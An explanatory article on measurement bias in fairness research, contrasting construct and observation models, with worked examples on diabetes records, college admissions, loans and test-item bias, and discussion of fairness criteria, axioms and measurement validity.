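# Construct and observation models of measurement bias in fairness research

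## How a gap between groups can appear in recorded data

In research on fair machine learning, measurement bias is a distortion in data about people that arises when the recording process works differently for different groups. Developers train models on records of hospital spending and diagnoses, police arrests, and school test marks because they cannot directly observe health need, offending or ability. The characteristic or outcome that a decision should depend on is the *construct*, and a recorded quantity that stands in for it is a *proxy*. When the records differ between two groups, the people may differ, the recording may differ, or both. Researchers separate these possibilities with a *construct model*, which describes how the true characteristics and outcomes arise in a population, and an *observation model*, which describes how they become data.

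In an invented example, a health authority holds files on two groups, *a* and *b*, of 1,000 people each. Doctors have recorded a diagnosis of diabetes in 270 files in group *a* and 180 in group *b*, so the recorded rates are 27% and 18%. No healthy person has a recorded diagnosis, but doctors have missed some people who are ill, and two different explanations fit these counts exactly.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
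|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 270 (27%) | 180 (18%) |
| If recording is unequal: true cases | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| If recording is unequal: share of true cases recorded | 90% | 60% |
| If illness is unequal: true cases | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) |
| If illness is unequal: share of true cases recorded | 90% | 90% |

If recording is unequal, the two groups are equally ill, and doctors have missed 120 people in group *b* against 30 in group *a*. If illness is unequal, doctors miss one case in ten in both groups, and group *a* has more diabetes. An authority that allocates places on a care programme in proportion to diagnoses would give group *a* 60% of them. That share matches the need if illness is unequal, but the right share is half if recording is unequal. The counts alone do not show which account is true.

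### From people to records

Some notation makes the two accounts easier to compare. A is a person's group. Y* is the true outcome, 1 for someone who has diabetes and 0 for someone who does not, and Y is the recorded outcome, the entry in the file. X stands for the features, meaning other characteristics that help to predict the outcome, such as age or weight. The files may contain a faulty version of these, X′, and they may leave some people out altogether, so let S be 1 for a person who appears in the data and 0 for one who does not. The whole path from people to records is then a product of two factors:

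P(A, X, Y*, X′, Y, S) = P(A, X, Y*) × P(X′, Y, S | A, X, Y*)

The factor P(A, X, Y*) is the construct model. The other factor, the probability of each possible record given the truth about a person, is the observation model. Any joint probability can be split this way, so the only assumption in the equation is that everyone's group is recorded correctly. An analyst makes further assumptions when specifying the factors. The analyst sees A, X′ and Y only for people with S = 1.

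In the diabetes example, the files include everyone and contain no false diagnoses, so the recorded rate is the true rate times the chance that a doctor records a true case. For group *b*, that gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 on one account and 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 on the other. The account with unequal recording contains *group-dependent error*, meaning that two equally ill people have different chances of a diagnosis because they belong to different groups. The account with unequal illness also contains errors, but they satisfy *measurement invariance*, the condition that people with the same true value have the same distribution of recorded values whatever their group.

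The closest published version of this scheme is *Bias on Demand*, a framework by Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) for generating artificial data with known biases. Their construct stage is Y* = f(X) + ε, where ε is random noise, and their observation stage has one function that turns true features into recorded ones and another that does the same for outcomes. They apply the framework to a gap between groups in scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, assuming that the groups would have equal skills without any bias. If the scores reflect skills accurately, the groups' skills differ, which they attribute to historical bias, meaning disadvantage that has already changed the people concerned. If the scores are a poor guide to skills, the same gap can come entirely from measurement bias. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) reuses their generator,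 in which one set of parameters shifts a group's true values and a separate set shifts only the proxies.

### Classifiers and the measures of their fairness

A classifier is a rule that uses data about a person to predict an outcome, usually as a yes or a no. Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 and predict yes if the score is above a threshold. Fairness measures compare the predictions, written Ŷ, across groups.

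Suppose that group *a* has 300 true cases of illness and group *b* has 200, and that a classifier flags people for a diabetes check. It flags 240 of the ill and 70 of the healthy in group *a*, and 160 of the ill and 80 of the healthy in group *b*.

| Measure | Meaning | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group with the outcome | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
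| True positive rate | Share flagged among people with the outcome | 240 of 300 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people without it | 70 of 700 = 10% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share with the outcome among people flagged | 240 of 310 = 77% | 160 of 240 = 67% |
| Rate of positive decisions | Share of the group flagged | 310 of 1,000 = 31% | 240 of 1,000 = 24% |

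*Calibration* concerns scores instead of yes-or-no answers. A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. It is calibrated by group if this holds within each group.

Three criteria of fairness build on these rates:

- Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
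- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, A = b).
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which adds the same equation for Y* = 0.

The diabetes classifier meets equal opportunity and equalised odds but fails demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the first two criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They pointed out that a firm can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at the same rate. Where base rates differ, even a classifier that is always right fails demographic parity.

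Suppose instead that both groups have a true base rate of 30% and recording is unequal. A classifier with the same true and false positive rates would flag 310 people in each group, with a positive predictive value of 77%, and would meet all three criteria. Whether the criteria conflict here depends on which explanation of the 27% and 18% is right.

Hardt and colleagues define their criteria for the true outcome, Y*, and assume that the labelled data contain it. An auditor who has only files must use the recorded outcome, Y, instead. The "true positive rate" is then the share flagged among people with a diagnosis, which leaves out every ill person whom the doctors missed. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, says that equal error rates on an inadequate target variable do no good.

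### Where the framing comes from, and its many names

Test designers met this problem long before computer scientists did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how researchers in education and employment tried to define an unfair test after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered the equivalent of equalised odds in 1976. Researchers were also already questioning the target that tests were meant to predict. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as unequal chances of a job for people with equal probabilities of success in it, but recognised that nobody can observe a probability of success. Thorndike complained that the debate had treated the available criterion score as "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". In 1979 Scheuneman shifted the focus from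 decisions to measurement. Under Scheuneman's definition, which is measurement invariance for a single question, a test question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever their group.

The explicit model of error comes from statistics. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this approach, called "measurement modelling", from the quantitative social sciences into machine learning. Its first example is height. A reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The error therefore depends on the group, and more data of the same kind will not cancel it. The gap between a construct and its record can be wider when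 the construct is less tangible. For example, the documentation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

The model that separates people from the data about them owes most to Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian's *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They place people's real attributes in a "construct space" and their records in an "observed space", with an observation process leading from the first to the second. In their example, a college wants to admit applicants with grit but has only a score from a survey in which applicants describe themselves. They argue that what fairness can mean depends on what one assumes about the observation process and about the groups.

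Later papers kept the structure and renamed its parts. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) models an evaluation, such as a job interview, as transforming the distribution of people's "true utility" into an observed one. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) factorises the joint distribution much as above and adds further proxies that are free of the bias. Most of the new names come from work on yes-or-no labels. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020) calls the hidden truth a "latent fair decision". In *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024), it is a "fair (clean)" label that somebody has flipped for members of certain groups. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), the "biasing mechanism" that links the hidden and observed labels is a short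 logic program. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a whole "fair world" behind the dataset in *How to be fair?*

| Work | Name for the truth | Name for the record |
|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | Construct space | Observed space |
| Jacobs and Wallach | Construct, latent variable | Measurement, observed variable |
| Choi and colleagues | Latent fair decision, D_f | Observed label, D |
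| Celis and colleagues | True utility | Observed distribution |
| Favier and colleagues | Fair world, P | Dataset distribution, P_D |
| *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* | Fair or clean label, Z | Label, Y |
| Adriaensen and colleagues | Unbiased label, Y | Biased label, Ỹ |
| *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* | Y_true | Y_obs |

These equivalents are loose because "fair" often means more than "true". Choi and colleagues assume that the latent fair decision is independent of the group, and Adriaensen and colleagues assume the same of the unbiased label unless they state otherwise. In the diabetes files, that assumption rules out unequal illness as an explanation before anyone has looked at the evidence. Favier and colleagues allow two kinds of fair world. In one, the groups have equal base rates. In the other, which they call "We're All Equal", group membership makes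 no difference among people with the same features, so base rates can still differ. Friedler and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for the assumption that the groups hardly differ in the construct.

### When a bias is removable

A recording bias is *removable* if the available data, together with stated assumptions, are enough to recover the true outcome rate for each group or the best classifier for the true outcome. Recovering a group's rate usually requires less information than recovering the classifier. Suppose a separate study tests a random sample of people for diabetes and finds that doctors record 90% of true cases in group *a* and 60% in group *b*. The corrected counts are then 270 / 0.90 = 300 cases in group *a* and 180 / 0.60 = 300 in group *b*, so the gap disappears. But the records still don't identify the 120 people in group *b* whose diabetes went unrecorded. Favier and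 colleagues raise this difficulty for health spending as a proxy for health, where a correction that changes the wrong patients' labels may make the data even less accurate.

A classifier therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that doctors miss every ill person in group *b* with the same probability, whatever that person's features. Then, for any features x,

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = b) = 0.60 × P(Y* = 1 | X = x, A = b)

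Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of the patients who have a disease. If 33% of some type of patient have a diagnosis, then 55% have the disease. A classifier trained on the diagnoses that flags anyone above 50% will miss these patients, and dividing its scores by 0.60 corrects the error. This correction assumes that doctors miss cases at the same rate across patients, so a single factor no longer works if they mostly overlook the young. Choi and colleagues make an assumption of this kind and show that without one, many different versions of the hidden label fit the same data equally well. If the recording probabilities also have to be learned in training, the best classifier is no longer unique, so Adriaensen and colleagues take them from knowledge of the field or from a small sample that has both the recorded and the true labels.

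All of this assumes that the bias entered at the observation stage. If the groups' true rates of illness differ, dividing group *b*'s 180 diagnoses by 0.60 adds 100 patients who do not exist. The true gap of 30% against 20% may well be unjust, perhaps because of worse food or harder work, but statistical correction cannot make it more accurate. People can still choose how to act on the difference or try to change the conditions that produce it.

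The right correction also depends on where in the observation stage the error occurs. When the errors are in the recorded outcome and depend only on the true outcome and the group, Favier and colleagues show that the recorded probability for people with given features is a straight-line function of the true one. When the error is in who enters the data, and entry depends only on the same two things, the true odds are multiplied by a constant factor for each group. For example, if ill people are half as likely as healthy people to have a file, a true rate of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, becomes odds of 3 to 14, or a recorded rate of about 18%. Group *b*'s figure could also have arisen this way, and in that case dividing by 0.60 would be the wrong correction.

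Errors in the features can distort a classifier's predictions even when the recorded outcomes are correct. Adriaensen and colleagues mention days worked in the past three years as a proxy for job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave. Baumann and colleagues used simulated admissions data to test the common advice to hide group membership from the classifier. Hiding it changed nothing when the groups' skills differed, because the features already reflected the difference. When only the test scores were inaccurate, hiding it could create unfairness, because a classifier given group membership can correct for the error in the scores. They also adjusted the decision thresholds for each group after training. This effectively mitigated several types of bias, but not measurement bias in the outcome, because the thresholds can only be set using the faulty records.

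## The construct model, or what is true of the people

The college that wants applicants with grit, meaning passion and perseverance towards a goal, has only their survey scores to go on. Friedler and colleagues add the college's decision to this picture, which gives three spaces:

- The *construct space* contains the applicants as they really are, on the characteristics that the college wants to base its decision on. Here that means their actual grit.
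- The *observed space* contains their records, such as the survey scores. An observation process g assigns a record g(p) to each person p.
- The *decision space* contains the outcomes. These may be "admit" and "reject", or a predicted level of performance to which the college later applies a cut-off.

Each space has a distance between its members. In the observed space, this could be the difference between two survey scores. In the construct space, it is how much two applicants really differ for the purpose of the decision, and Friedler and colleagues assume that this distance is correct. The college's rule can only use records to make decisions, but Friedler and colleagues define fairness by comparing decisions with the construct.

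In the notation P(A, X, Y*), X denotes the true features, which belong to the construct space. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) also distinguish the true outcome from the recorded one. For a criminal defendant, Y* is whether the person will commit another crime, Y is whether the records will show one, and Ŷ is the risk score.

### Two axioms about the construct

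Since the college cannot inspect the construct space, it has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues formulate two possible assumptions as axioms.

"What you see is what you get" concerns the mapping from construct to record. Take any two people, p and q, and compare the true distance between them with the distance between their records. The *distortion* of the mapping is the smallest number ρ for which every pair satisfies

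|d(p, q) − d(g(p), g(q))| ≤ ρ

The axiom is that some mapping from the construct space to the observed space distorts distances by at most ε, a small number such as 0.01. A survey that adds five points to everybody's score still satisfies it, because the distances between people stay the same.

Friedler and colleagues' axiom "we're all equal" concerns only the construct, not the records. It states that, in the construct space, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is below some ε. If each group's distribution of grit is a heap of sand, this is the least average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other. Friedler and colleagues require only that ε be above zero, but the axiom rules out very little unless ε is small.

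Yeom and Tschantz use simpler, exact versions of these assumptions for outcomes. "What you see is what you get" means Y* = Y, and "we're all equal" means Y* is independent of A.

Many writers treat the axioms as opposites because people who believe that the groups are equal will blame the records if they show a gap, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) explain in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the axioms contradict each other when the records differ between groups. If the records show no gap, both can be true. Both can also be false, as in the diabetes files from the previous section. Each row below fits the recorded rates of 27% in group *a* and 18% in group *b*.

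| Account | True rates, *a* and *b* | Share of cases recorded, *a* and *b* | "We're all equal" | "What you see is what you get" (exact version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal recording | 30%, 30% | 90%, 60% | True | False |
| Accurate files | 27%, 18% | 100%, 100% | False | True |
| Unequal illness, equal recording | 30%, 20% | 90%, 90% | False | False |
| Unequal illness and unequal recording | 30%, 24% | 90%, 75% | False | False |

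When illness rates differ between groups but cases are recorded at the same rate in every group, measurement invariance holds, even though the files still miss one case in ten. Friedler and colleagues group this kind of error, noise that affects everyone alike, with the "what you see is what you get" worldview, because standard methods for learning from noisy data can handle it.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either axiom holds in practice, so they propose a scale between them. They assume that the true gap is a fraction α of the recorded gap:

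|P(Y* = 1 | A = a) − P(Y* = 1 | A = b)| = α × |P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)|

"We're all equal" corresponds to α = 0, and accurate records give α = 1. In the last row of the table, the true gap is 6 points and the recorded gap is 9, so α is two thirds. In the row above it, the true gap is 10 points and the recorded gap is 9, so α would have to be about 1.1, but Yeom and Tschantz only allow values from 0 to 1. Their scale therefore covers records that exaggerate a difference but not records that understate one.

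### What the theorems assume

Friedler and colleagues call a decision process *fair* if any two people who are at most ε apart in the construct space receive decisions that are at most ε′ apart. The definition places no limit on how much decisions can differ for people who are more than ε apart.

To achieve this, they consider an *individual fairness mechanism*, a rule from records to decisions that adds little distortion of its own and gives every possible decision to somebody. Without the second condition, a college could qualify by rejecting everyone. Their first theorem is that such a mechanism guarantees fairness if "what you see is what you get" holds. Suppose grit runs from 0 to 1 and two applicants differ by at most 0.02. If the survey and the rule each have a distortion of at most 0.01, the applicants' scores differ by at most 0.03 and their decisions by at most 0.04.

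The guarantee no longer holds without the axiom. If the survey understates grit by 0.3 for everyone in group *b*, two equally gritty applicants from different groups will have scores 0.3 apart. A rule that follows the scores this closely will then give them decisions at least 0.29 apart.

Yes-or-no decisions are a problem even when the records are accurate. If the college admits only some applicants, the decision has to change somewhere along the range of survey scores. Two applicants on either side of that point may have scores only 0.001 apart but receive opposite decisions, which are a distance of 1 apart if that is the distance set between "admit" and "reject". Friedler and colleagues conclude that a discrete set of decisions rules out fairness as they define it.

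This proof assumes that applicants fill the scale without gaps, but a real college with 200 applicants might find nobody between 0.60 and 0.65 and put its cut-off there. The proof also assumes that each applicant is definitely admitted or rejected, with no lottery. The 2012 definition of individual fairness by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which inspired this one, compares people's probabilities of each outcome, so a lottery that gives two near-identical applicants a 51% and a 49% chance of admission treats them similarly. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about sharp cut-offs, which treat some nearly equal applicants very differently however good the data are.

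The other goal, *non-discrimination*, concerns groups. A process is non-discriminatory if it has little group skew from construct to decision, meaning it does not shift the groups relative to each other much more than it rearranges people within them. A *group fairness mechanism* is a rule that gives all groups nearly the same distribution of decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, this is demographic parity within a tolerance.

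Friedler and colleagues prove that a group fairness mechanism guarantees non-discrimination if "we're all equal" holds. Under that assumption, the groups are at most ε apart in the construct space, and the mechanism keeps them at most ε′ apart in the decisions, so their relative position changes by no more than the larger of the two numbers. The theorem holds however biased the records are, but it guarantees nothing about how individuals are treated. For example, a college could meet the group condition by admitting every second name on an alphabetical list of each group.

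If the groups really differ, a group fairness mechanism can itself discriminate. Friedler and colleagues describe two groups that differ in the construct and even more in the records. In an invented example, each group has 100 applicants and a college has 100 places.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with enough grit | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants with enough grit according to the survey | 70 | 30 |
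| Places if the college follows the survey | 70 | 30 |
| Places under demographic parity | 50 | 50 |

If the college follows the survey, it gives group *a* ten places too many. Demographic parity gives the group ten too few, so the college rejects at least ten gritty applicants from group *a* and admits at least ten from group *b* who lack the grit it wants. Friedler and colleagues count this as discrimination against group *a*.

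Yeom and Tschantz calculate how much demographic parity limits accuracy, which they measure against the true outcome and average over the two groups. Accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus half the true gap, which is 1 − 0.20 / 2 = 90% here. They propose instead that the gap in decisions be at most α times the recorded gap. In this example α is 20 / 40 = 0.5, so the gap may be 20 points, which permits the correct split of 60 and 40. But the test ignores which group the gap favors, so giving 40 places to group *a* and 60 to group *b* would also pass. Yeom and Tschantz intend the test to detect a problem and do not claim that a model that passes is free of problems.

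They also prove that equalised odds fits "what you see is what you get", the assumption that the recorded outcomes are the true ones. Under that assumption, a classifier with equal true and false positive rates across groups cannot produce a larger gap in decisions than the gap in true outcomes, but it can if the records are wrong. Equalised odds therefore relies on accurate records, as individual fairness does, even though it measures fairness between groups.

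This weakens the pairing of individual mechanisms with one axiom and group mechanisms with the other. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, challenges the individual half of the pairing. If a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points, it can treat an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600, and apply individual fairness to the adjusted scores. Friedler and colleagues' claim that only group mechanisms avoid discrimination when records are biased therefore holds only for rules that compare unadjusted records. They note that the true distances would be knowable if somebody supplied the mapping from construct to record, but an adjustment such as the 100 points is difficult to justify.

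### Ability at which time?

Whether those 100 points are an error depends on what the college wants to know. If poor schools have left some applicants weaker at mathematics, the SAT may measure their mathematical skill correctly and still understate what they could have learned at better schools.

In another invented example, groups *a* and *b* had the same potential at birth, but the average score on an admissions test is 600 in group *a* and 540 in group *b*. Researchers have traced the whole gap to its causes. Questions that work less well for group *b* account for 20 points, worse schools for 30, and other events in childhood, such as illness, for 10.

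| Construct | True gap | Recording error |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at application | 40 points | 20 points |
| Ability if schooling had been equal | 10 points | 50 points |
| Ability at birth | 0 points | 60 points |

The applicants, their histories and their scores are the same in every row, but the construct model and the observation model both change. "We're all equal" is true only of ability at birth. If the college wants to measure ability at application, removing the whole 60-point gap would overcorrect by 40 points. If it wants to measure ability at birth, removing only 20 points would leave 40 points of error. The college cannot use test statistics to decide which construct it should measure.

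Friedler and colleagues describe three philosophies of admission that roughly match these rows. A college may reward the achievement and intelligence applicants have when they apply, or look for innate potential regardless of what has happened since birth. It may also aim to be a social equaliser and try to imagine each applicant with the same class background. Drawing on the economist John Roemer, they relate such choices to the point in life at which society should stop levelling the playing field and hold people responsible for their own efforts.

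Friedler and colleagues also use "we're all equal" for two different beliefs, because the mathematics is the same for both. One is that the groups have the same abilities. The other is that the groups differ in ability, for reasons outside people's control, and that the college should treat them as if they did not. A study that found a real gap in ability at application would refute the first belief but not the second.

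Hertweck and colleagues object to the merger for this kind of reason. They add a *potential space* for what people are born with and reserve the construct space for the abilities people have actually developed. They call everything that turns equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias", and they use "measurement bias" for distortion in how that ability is recorded. "We're all equal" then becomes two claims, one about potential and one about developed ability, and a person can accept both, either or neither. In the test example, only the claim about potential is true. Life's bias accounts for 40 points and measurement bias for 20. They treat whether those 40 points are just as a further moral question.

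The same choice arises in lending. Binns imagines a bank whose files show that women have repaid loans less often than men, partly because clerks have been more lenient with men who paid late, and partly because women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank wants to know who will repay on time, the clerks' leniency introduces a recording error, but the cost of raising children alone really does affect repayment. That cost is a distortion only if the construct is how people would repay if such costs fell equally on men and women. In the German credit dataset that informed this example, the share of women with a favourable label is 11 percentage points lower than the share of men, and the labels alone cannot show how much of that gap is due to either cause.

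### Contested constructs and the validity of measures

Even when people agree on the date, they may disagree about what "ability" means. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct *essentially contested* when it has several meanings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. Their examples include fairness, race, gender, a candidate's quality and the similarity of two people.

The theorems above assume that distance in the construct space correctly measures how similar two people are, which is a problem because similarity can be disputed. Two admissions officers may disagree about whether a gifted violinist with average grades is close to a gifted mathematician with no hobbies. They then have different construct spaces, and each could use the same theorem to defend decisions that the other considers unfair.

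Jacobs and Wallach ask analysts to say which meaning of a construct they have chosen, but do not require everyone to agree on that meaning before measurement begins. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, treat this as a separate step, in which researchers define a construct explicitly and break it into measurable parts before they score anything. If researchers skip this step, their measure still defines the construct in practice, as Jacobs (2021) observes in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*. For example, an employer who measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years has defined quality as pay, and has built existing pay gaps between men and women into the definition.

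Once analysts have chosen a meaning, they can assess *construct validity*, or whether a measure captures that meaning. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures of the construct? |
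| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict things that should be related to the construct? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

They also ask about reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar results. One of their examples is the "value-added" models that many American school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so these scores have poor reliability and little face validity.

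Content validity is weak because the models measure effective teaching only by test scores. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents, which is evidence against convergent validity. The consequences are also troubling, because districts have used the scores to decide who keeps a job, and teachers have responded by teaching to the test.

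EVAAS, a widely used model, consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils learning English. As with the diabetes files, two explanations fit. Better teachers may avoid those schools, or the scores may reflect disadvantages that the teachers did not cause. Jacobs and Wallach consider the second explanation far more likely. Researchers could find all of these weaknesses without observing "teacher effectiveness" itself.

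### If nobody can observe the construct, can an analyst assume anything?

A sceptic may object that this gives analysts too much freedom. In the example with 100 places, an analyst who wants equal numbers from each group can set α to 0, one who wants to keep the 70–30 split can set it to 1, and other values justify any split in between. The survey data, which show a gap of 40 points, are consistent with every choice. Yeom and Tschantz concede that their criterion often cannot be tested, because it refers to the true outcome. They value it as a way to organise the tests that people can carry out, and they leave the choice of α to "social research and public dialogue".

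The usual reply is that every use of the data already involves such an assumption. A college that admits people on their raw survey scores to find the grittiest acts as if those scores ranked applicants correctly, which is a choice about the construct even if the college doesn't recognize it as one. Binns argues that developers cannot apply meaningful fairness constraints without contestable assumptions about facts and values, though they may decide not to use a machine learning system at all.

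This reply shows that unadjusted data are not neutral, but it gives no reason to prefer one assumption to another, so an analyst could still pick the convenient one. To answer that objection, analysts need evidence that can count against a claim about a construct they can't observe.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a statistical test of this kind. One application is a model for law school admissions that uses applicants' admission test scores and college grades. The construct is success in law school, which is hard to define, so Coston uses three acceptable proxies: first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Gender and race are "impermissible" proxies, meaning outcomes that the model should not be predicting. The test has four steps:

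1. Recalibrate the model's score separately for each proxy, so that it becomes a probability of that outcome.
2. Calculate each person's prediction error for every proxy.
3. Rank the errors within each person.
4. Test whether the error for gender, or for race, tends to rank higher than the errors for the acceptable proxies.

If it does, the model predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the impermissible one and passes. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its score correlated at 0.39 with race, 0.22 to 0.29 with the three acceptable proxies, and almost not at all with gender. Coston also tried a model trained to hide race. Its score correlated at 0.10 with race, less than with any acceptable proxy, but it did not pass either.

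Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive. In this data, even a score with no information about race might fail, because about 93% of the people are white. Giving everyone a 93% probability of being white predicts race with a small average error, while giving everyone a 50% probability of having grades above the median produces a larger one. Recalibration does not remove this difference. A pass is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting gender, but it cannot show that law school grades measure success equally well for men and women.

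Evidence limits an analyst's assumptions more for some constructs than for others. Doctors can test a sample of people for diabetes. A college can compare applicants' ability with their later coursework, although its own grading may be flawed. The ability applicants would have had with equal schooling is much harder to check, because no test can measure what they would have learned. Estimating it requires a causal study of how schools affect test scores, and without one the sceptic's objection stands.

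## The observation model, or how people become records

When doctors test a sample of people for diabetes, they can compare each result with the person's file and see what is wrong with the file. The diagnosis may be missing or false, or the recorded weight may be out of date. Some people may have no file. The observation model has to cover all of these faults.

Survey statisticians came to group such faults under the name *total survey error*. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, defines it as representation errors, which concern who is in the data, plus measurement errors, which are wrong entries about somebody in the data. In *Fares on Fairness*, which they call a thought piece, Schenk, Kern and Buskirk (2025) bring this framework and a generalisation of it, Total Data Quality, to fair machine learning. They have in mind a developer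 whose model is accurate overall but works badly for one group, and who needs to trace the problem back to the data. Sorting the errors is useful because different faults need different repairs, but the developer still has to find out how large each error is.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

P(Y | Y*, X, A) describes errors in the outcome. It is the probability that a person with true outcome Y*, features X and group A is recorded as having outcome Y. It applies to health spending as a record of health need and to arrests as a record of offending. If the features don't affect these errors, a yes-or-no outcome and two groups require only four numbers. Each group has one probability that a true yes is recorded as a no, and another that a true no is recorded as a yes.

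Adriaensen and colleagues give an example about loans. The true outcome is whether an applicant can repay, and the recorded outcome is whether the file shows an approved loan. Applicants from poor neighbourhoods who can repay have a 21% chance of losing the loan to bias. Random mistakes then flip some entries, with the same probability for everyone. If that probability is 5%, the files look like this:

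| Share with an approved loan on file | Poor neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who can repay | 76% | 95% |
| Applicants who cannot repay | 5% | 5% |

The random mistakes affect both columns. The bias accounts for the 19-point gap among people who can all repay. A model that learns creditworthiness from these files will underrate applicants from poor neighbourhoods, which is label bias.

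### Random, equal and group-dependent error

Suppose clinics weigh their patients. If the scales are off by a few hundred grams in either direction, and the errors centre on zero, the error is random. If every scale shows 2 kg too much, the error is equal for everyone. If only the scales in group *b*'s clinics show 2 kg too much, the error depends on the group. Repeated weighing reduces the random error and comparing the groups cancels the equal one, but neither removes the group-dependent error.

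Measurement invariance rules out group-dependent error. For an outcome, it requires that for every value of Y*,

P(Y | Y*, A = a) = P(Y | Y*, A = b)

For a feature, invariance requires that P(X′ | X, A) not depend on A. The whole distribution of records has to match across groups, so a difference in scatter alone violates it. If group *b*'s scales are right on average but often miss by 5 kg, while group *a*'s rarely miss by more than 1 kg, more people of healthy weight in group *b* will be recorded as overweight. Invariance is also compatible with very bad data, since scales that showed everyone a random number would satisfy it.

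The equation leaves out the other features, which matters when recording depends on a feature that differs between the groups. Suppose doctors record 90% of diabetes cases among people over 50 and 60% among younger people, regardless of group. In group *a*, 80% of the people with diabetes are over 50, and in group *b* only 20% are. Doctors then record 84% of the cases in group *a* and 66% in group *b*. The files understate illness more in group *b*, so measurement invariance fails, even though doctors record cases at the same rate in both groups among people of the same age. An analyst who knows the patients' ages can correct the counts without knowing anybody's group, by dividing the diagnoses of older people by 0.9 and those of younger people by 0.6.

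*The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a real case with this structure. When students could not sit proper exams during the COVID-19 pandemic, an algorithm estimated their grades, using their schools' past performance as a proxy for their ability. Two equally able students at different schools could therefore get different grades. If one group mostly attends schools with poor past results, such a formula lowers that group's grades even though it does not use group membership as an input.

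### Test questions that work differently for equally able people

A test question that fails Scheuneman's 1979 definition of an unbiased one shows *differential item functioning*, meaning that equally able members of two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A common model for the chance that a person of ability θ in group g gives the right answer is

P(correct | θ, A = g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_g × (θ − d_g)))

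Here d_g is the difficulty of the question for group g, the ability at which half of the group's test-takers get it right. The slope s_g is how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The question works the same way for both groups if its difficulty and slope are the same for both.

A reading question about sailing is easier for pupils who have been on a boat. If the slope is 1 for both groups and the difficulty is 0 for group *a* and 0.5 for group *b*, group *b* is at a disadvantage at every level of ability. Among pupils with ability 0, 50% of group *a* and 38% of group *b* answer correctly. Among pupils with ability 1, the figures are 73% and 62%.

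The pattern is harder to spot when the slopes differ. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues) describes a "compensatory" form of bias, in which a test overstates one group's scores at one end of the scale and understates them at the other. The groups' average scores can then be equal even though the test is biased. Suppose true scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the test measures group *a* accurately but halves each group *b* member's distance from the average, both groups still average 50. But a college that admits everyone who scores above 60 takes 16% of group *a* and 2% of group *b*.

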